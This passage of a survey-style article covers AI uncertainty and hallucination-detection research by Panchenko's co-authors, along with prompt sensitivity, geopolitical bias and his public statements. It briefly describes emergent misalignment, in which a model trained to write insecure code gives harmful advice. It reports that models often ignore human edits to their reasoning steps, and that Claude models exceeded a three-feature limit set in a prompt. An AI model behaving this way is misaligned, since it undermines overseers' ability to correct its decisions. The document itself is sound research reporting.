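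If "1958" has a probability of 0.4 and "1959" has 0.1, CCP is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so the uncertainty is 0.2. The plain probability of "1958" would give an uncertainty of 0.6, mostly because the sentence could have continued with a place or a month. If "1959" instead has 0.4, and "Michigan" and "August" have 0.1 each, the plain uncertainty is still 0.6, but CCP falls to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 because the model gives two different years the same probability. To get the uncertainty of a whole claim, the program multiplies the CCPs of the claim's words and subtracts the product from 1. Function words such as "in" have a CCP of 1.

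Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of 100 famous people in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and used GPT-4 to split the biographies into single claims. FactScore, a program that looks claims up in Wikipedia, labelled the English claims as supported or not, and people labelled those in the other languages. The figures below are ROC-AUC, the chance that a method rates a random false claim as more uncertain than a random true one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

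| Language and model | CCP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| English, Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| English, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.68 | 0.63 |

CCP came first every time, although its leads in Chinese and with GPT-4 are well within the margin of error. A score of 0.66 means the method puts about one pair in three in the wrong order, so a reader who trusted its highlighting would still miss many false claims.

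On 100 English claims that people had checked by hand, CCP scored 0.78 and FactScore 0.72. CCP has no access to any source, yet it matched FactScore, which consults Wikipedia, though 100 claims are too few to establish which is better. CCP adds only 3% to 8% to the running time. In the later benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, which used GPT-4 as the labeller, CCP was again the best method for biographies in every language except Chinese, where it tied with asking the model.

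### A signal in the attention weights

Sample-diversity methods take a lot of computation because the model has to answer every question several times. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal within a single answer. An LLM has many attention heads, components that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. They found that a few heads normally put a lot of weight on the immediately preceding token, and that this weight drops when the model writes something false. When asked what King Henry holds in a portrait of Henry VIII, Llama 3.1 answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and the weight in one such head fell sharply at the word "falcon".

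Their method, RAUQ, selects in each layer the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a confidence *c* for each token from the token's probability *p*, the attention weight *a* and the confidence of the token before:

cᵢ = α × pᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × cᵢ₋₁

The last term includes the previous token's confidence, so a token that follows from an uncertain one does not get full confidence. In an example with α = 0.2 and otherwise invented values, a token has a probability of 0.9 and the previous token has a confidence of 0.8. The new confidence is 0.63 if the attention weight is 0.7, but only 0.24 if the weight is 0.1, although the token's probability is the same. The program averages the negative logarithms of these confidence values over the answer and takes the highest result among the middle layers.

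In tests with nine models and twelve datasets, RAUQ had the best average results among the unsupervised methods. It added 0.3% to the running time with Llama 3.1, compared with 450% for semantic entropy and 820% for SAR. Methods trained on labelled errors did slightly better than RAUQ on data like their training data, but much worse on other data. But RAUQ requires the model's attention weights, so it does not work on a commercial model through its public interface.

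Attention also matters less in models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones people normally use. For these models, Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the weight for the attention term.

### Deciding when to look something up

When uncertainty is high, a system can abstain, or it can search for documents and try again. Searching for every question takes time, and irrelevant documents can mislead the model. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system can use ordinary uncertainty scores to decide when a search is worthwhile. Panchenko is the last author of the paper, which came largely from Skoltech and AIRI.

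The model first answers without searching. If a small classifier rates the uncertainty score as too high, the system searches Wikipedia and the model answers again. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 such scores with eight more complex systems, some of which search repeatedly as they reason. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. Maximum entropy, one of the simple scores, uses the least certain token in the answer.

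| Questions | Never search | Always search | Maximum entropy | Best elaborate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% (0.73) | 49.6% (0.98) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% (0.22) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.8% (3.45) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% (0.95) | 45.6% (2.92) |

The strongest evidence for the idea comes from TriviaQA, where constant searching made the answers worse, while the simple score improved them with about one search for every five questions. The last two datasets contain questions that require several facts. The score called for a search on nearly all of them, so it saved almost no searches. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the results on such questions as comparable to those of the elaborate systems, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA the simple score is eight points behind. All the figures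 come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 500 questions per dataset.

### Letting language models design the score

People had designed all of these scores by hand. Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to design new ones in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. Panchenko was again a co-author, and Elena Tutubalina of AIRI was the last author. The search starts from a short Python program that computes sequence probability. In each of about 500 rounds, an LLM receives a few earlier programs with their results and writes two new ones. The system tests these on claims from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the better programs are more likely to appear in later prompts.

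The best programs beat sequence probability, the strongest hand-made method in this test, on six of nine sets of claims and tied on one. The largest relative gain in ROC-AUC was 6.7%. On new PopQA claims, the top program scored 0.83 and sequence probability scored 0.74. On X-Fact, the same program scored 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The LLMs also produced different kinds of programs. Those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were short and often gave more weight to the last tokens of a claim. The prompt allowed at most three features, but Anthropic's Claude models regularly used 10 to 30, and their programs still worked better on new data.

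Few of the gains carried over to longer answers and other tasks. On these, the programs evolved on claims did no better than sequence probability on average, and those evolved for the new task only matched the best existing methods. In the same comparison, RAUQ had an average PRR of 0.546 on an instruction-trained Llama model, compared with 0.544 for sequence probability.

### Confident errors

Every method described so far relies on some sign of uncertainty in the model. If the training text often repeats a false belief, the model may assign the false answer a high probability and give it in every sample. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 was wrong but RAUQ gave a low uncertainty score, the answer was usually a common misconception.

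*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) turns this weakness into a general objection, arguing that the main methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with one another and that researchers mistake this consistency for correctness. It calls for testing on confident errors instead of averaging over all errors. The objection applies to PRR because a method can score well by catching low-confidence errors while confident ones stay among the accepted answers.

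The most direct outside evidence is in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which concludes that detection methods mostly measure uncertainty the model already expresses. When the model was given the same question in several wordings, some wrong answers disappeared and others persisted through every version. Detection methods had difficulty detecting the persistent errors, which were also the hardest to correct, even with external knowledge. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) proposes its own confidence score but warns that such scores may also fail on unfamiliar questions and where the model has a systematic bias.

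Panchenko's co-authors had already conceded much of this. In 2024, Fadeeva and colleagues wrote that their method is "not bullet-proof" because it reflects only the internal state of a model that may have learned false information. Vazhentsev and colleagues present RAUQ as a complement to external checks and human oversight.

One of two more hopeful replies is that a model's internal values may show uncertainty that its answers do not. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of a mathematics question to which a small model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy would be low, but the model's internal vector still resembled those of uncertain cases. This single example, from a model with half a billion parameters, shows that such cases exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

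The other approach is to train the detector on known errors, which ties its score to truth as well as to consistency. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), Shelmanov and others added a small trained module to an LLM. They reported that it detected false claims better than any unsupervised method they tested, including on unfamiliar topics. Such training needs many labelled hallucinations, which PsiloQA, a dataset from Panchenko's group, provides.

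Despite both replies, a low uncertainty score does not guarantee that an answer is true. This is most troublesome for adaptive retrieval, because the system does not run the search that could correct a wrong answer if that answer has a low uncertainty score.

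## Work on hallucination, bias and misalignment, and public statements on AI risk

In 2025 and 2026 Panchenko also co-wrote studies of other ways language models can be unreliable. They examine how to find the false words in an answer, how a prompt's layout affects a model, whether a model's decision follows from its own reasoning, and whether it favours one country's version of history. He is neither the first nor the last author of any of the four papers discussed here, which came largely from AIRI and Skoltech.

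### PsiloQA: marking the false words

To train a program to detect hallucinations, researchers need answers in which the false words are already marked. Marking them by hand is slow, and most existing collections were in English. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, automated the work to build PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages:

1. OpenAI's model GPT-4o receives a passage from Wikipedia and writes three questions of varying difficulty, with answers.
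2. Other LLMs answer the questions without seeing the passage, so they often make mistakes.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marks the words that conflict with them.
4. Filters remove subjective or incomplete questions, refusals to answer and faulty markings.

PsiloQA contains errors that models actually made, whereas some earlier datasets used errors that an LLM inserted on purpose. It has 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples, with answers from 24 models. Nearly 23,000 examples are in English and only about 1,500 are in German.

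Rykov and colleagues put the cost of labelling PsiloQA with GPT-4o at $535, and estimated that human labelling of RAGTruth, a comparable English dataset, had cost about $3,000. They describe PsiloQA as more than 17 times cheaper, which does not match these figures. RAGTruth cost less than six times as much in total but, because it is much smaller, more than 60 times as much per example.

The main measure in the tests was intersection over union (IoU):

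IoU = characters marked by both the detector and the reference / characters marked by either

If the false passage is 10 characters long and a detector marks those 10 and 10 others, the IoU is 10/20, or 50%. The table gives results for four of the languages. Focus, like CCP, is an uncertainty score. The researchers trained mmBERT, a small multilingual model related to BERT, on PsiloQA.

| Method | English | Arabic | German | Chinese |
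|---|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT | 70.7% | 58.1% | 55.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, shown three examples | 40.0% | 35.5% | 23.6% | 42.8% |
| Focus | 45.7% | 36.9% | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| CCP | 45.7% | 35.7% | 33.3% | 27.4% |
| FactScore with GPT-4o | 25.8% | 20.8% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

mmBERT had the highest IoU in 12 of the 14 languages. The comparison with uncertainty scores is uneven, however, because mmBERT reads the Wikipedia passage along with the answer, while the uncertainty scores use only the model's own probabilities and attention. A company that has no trusted document to check against could not use mmBERT in this way. The uncertainty scores may also be worse at locating errors than the table suggests. All three that Rykov and colleagues tested had exactly the same IoU in English, Czech, Finnish and Hindi, probably because each did best by marking the whole answer as false.

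The quality of the dataset depends on GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and marked the errors. Three people checked 100 English examples. Their combined markings had an IoU of 71.0% with GPT-4o's, nearly as high as the average of 76.8% between pairs of people. Nobody repeated this check in the other 13 languages.

Results on Mu-SHROOM, a separate test set with human annotations in the same 14 languages, are indirect evidence that PsiloQA's labels are good enough to learn from. A detector trained on the English part of PsiloQA reached an IoU of 58.5% on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, against 40.3% for one trained on RAGTruth. Training on all the languages raised the German score from 38.4% to 64.1% but lowered the Finnish score from 61.7% to 51.7%. PsiloQA covers only short factual questions based on Wikipedia, so the results may not carry over to summaries, conversations or specialist documents.

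### Sensitivity to the format of a prompt

A model's answer can also change for reasons unrelated to its knowledge, such as the formatting of the prompt. One user might write "Question:" and label the options A, B and C, while another writes "QUESTION-" and numbers them. The meaning is the same, but the model may choose a different option. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared methods of reducing this sensitivity that earlier researchers had mostly tested separately.

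They tested eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 multiple-choice tasks. For each task they measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

Batch calibration gave the best results. It corrects a model's general preference for certain answers by subtracting the average score of each answer *y* over a batch of *B* questions:

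corrected score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/B) × Σ log P(y | xᵢ)

For example, suppose answer A scores −0.6 on one question and answer B scores −1.0, so the model would choose A. If A averages −0.4 over the batch and B averages −1.2, subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of −0.2 and +0.2, so the model chooses B instead.

Batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. Further training on examples in varied formats was meant to teach the model to ignore the format. It greatly improved accuracy but, surprisingly, reduced the spread on only one model. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), a later paper about which training strategies work, cites the comparison.

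Batch calibration depends on a balanced mix of answers. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that one answer was correct 90% of the time, the method performed worse than the ordinary prompt, because it treats a common answer as a sign of bias. This is a serious drawback for tasks such as fraud detection and content moderation, where most cases usually belong to one class.

The researchers also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. Batch calibration requires the model's probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide, so the researchers instead asked each question in several formats and took the most common answer.

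| Model | Average spread | Spread with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 points | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 points | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

Voting left accuracy almost unchanged, but it multiplies the computation by the number of formats. Even these models had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Models from late 2026 are considerably stronger than either, so the figures are little guide to how sensitive models still are. They are still useful for interpreting older benchmarks, where a two- or three-point lead between small models could come from the punctuation.

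The main tests did not cover longer answers. In a conference poster, Seleznyov and colleagues added a test on written solutions to mathematics problems. They found that the method used to select the next token could double a model's sensitivity to format, but the better method differed from model to model.

### Whether a decision follows from the working

Developers often have an LLM fill in a checklist or marking scheme before it gives a decision, partly so that a person can inspect and correct the intermediate steps. A teacher, for example, might change one item in the marking scheme and expect the grade to change. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits change the decision.

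The researchers chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into exactly one correct decision. Suppose a marking scheme gives three points for the right formula and two for the right units. A model marks both as correct and gives five points. The researchers then change the mark for units to "incorrect" and ask the model for the grade again, which should now be three.

They used two measures. Consistency before editing is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches its own steps. The stricter measure also requires the new decision to match the edited steps:

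strict faithfulness = share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

Here *m* is the steps, *y* is the decision and *C* is the rule, and an asterisk marks the versions after editing. In the example, a model that still gives five points after the edit was consistent before it but fails the strict measure. The table gives average results for the twelve open models in the study.

| Task | Consistent before editing | Strict faithfulness |
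|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims (AVeriTeC) | 70% | 46% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 46% | 23% |
| Checking statements against a table (TabFact) | 29% | 22% |

Larger models were not always better. On the programming task, the largest, Qwen3 235B, fell from 74% to 16%, probably because it could work out the output directly from the code without the edited steps. In that case, its answer may be correct for the original program. A low score on this task therefore means that a person cannot control the decision by editing the steps, not necessarily that the model reasons poorly.

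Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is discouraging for human oversight, where people normally edit to correct errors. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers could make corrections only on questions where the model had got the steps wrong, which were probably harder.

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to tell the model that someone might have edited the steps and that it should trust the steps over the original material. The effects were mixed. With the strongest wording, Qwen3 8B rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on checking claims.

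The second was to train the model on pairs of answers, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it. Qwen3 8B then reached 73% on chemistry grading. On claim checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% but its strict faithfulness stayed at about 30%, so a model can evidently become much more accurate without becoming easier to correct.

The third remedy was to have the model pass the steps to an ordinary program that applies the rule. In most cases this reduced the gap between the two measures to less than three percentage points. The design is sensible where a fixed rule exists, but many real decisions, including most medical diagnoses, have no such rule. It also makes the model's job much easier, because the model only has to copy the edited steps and the program makes the decision. The result therefore does not show that the model has learned to base its own decisions on the steps.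 The study switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so it does not show how models behave when they reason at length first.

### National viewpoints in historical disputes

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues tested whether models favour particular countries in disputes about history. They collected 109 events from 55 conflicts, each involving two of the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave the model a neutral description and two accounts, one from each country's point of view. The model could choose either account, or answer that both were equally correct or both wrong.

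The researchers tested two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B and the Russian model GigaChat-Max. The table shows the results for disputes between the United States and China. In the main test, the accounts had no country labels. The last column shows the results of a second test, in which the researchers labelled each account with the other country's name.

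| Model | US account | Chinese account | Equally correct | Both wrong | Both wrong, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 38.1% | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 42.9% | 4.8% | 76.2% |

GigaChat-Max also chose the American account over the Soviet one in 64% of answers, so a model's country of origin did not alone determine its preference. Asking for an unbiased answer hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account rose from 81% to 83%, and GigaChat-Max's fell from 71% to 67%. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had a far greater effect, and all four then chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time.

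Salnikov and colleagues conclude that LLMs have an explicit bias towards the United States. That conclusion is too broad, since two of the four models had no strong preference in the disputes with China. The percentages also come from only 14 events, with three answers to each. More importantly, a model that chooses one account more often is not necessarily biased, because that account may be more accurate or better written. The study has no independent measure of accuracy, and other language models drafted some of the descriptions and viewpoints before the researchers revised them.

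When the labels were swapped, three of the four models often rejected both accounts, which is reasonable when each has the wrong country's name on it. If the models had responded only to the country's name, they would have kept choosing the account labelled "USA", so the content of the accounts matters too. The firmest finding is that the choice can change greatly with the instructions and labels, which makes one answer from a chatbot poor evidence of a settled national preference.

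### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts to act against its developers' or users' intentions in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful advice about everyday matters. The effect does not appear in every model. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Panchenko as a co-author of an October 2025 preprint on the subject, with Oleg Rogov, Elena Tutubalina, Mikhail Seleznyov and others.

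### Public statements on AI safety and risk

Panchenko appears to have said little in public about AI risk. The most relevant statement is a talk on trustworthy LLMs at an international session on the future of AI at Skoltech, where researchers, engineers and companies met to set priorities for 2025 and 2026. According to a news item of 2 October (Skoltech, 2025), Panchenko recommended resources in many languages, rigorous evaluation, and control of toxicity and factual errors down to single tokens. The aim was for models to write fluently and also to do practical work reliably, including supporting experts in medicine and engineering.

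This is a summary by Panchenko's employer, Skoltech, and not a transcript. It covers the quality of present systems and includes no view on regulation or the dangers of more advanced AI. Another speaker, Mirko Farina, called for mandatory human control at critical steps and regular tests by independent teams, but Skoltech does not attribute those proposals to Panchenko.

Panchenko does not seem to have discussed AI risk or regulation in any Russian-language interview, though less prominent talks may exist. Panchenko's views on both are therefore unknown, and co-authorship of a paper on misalignment is not evidence of them.
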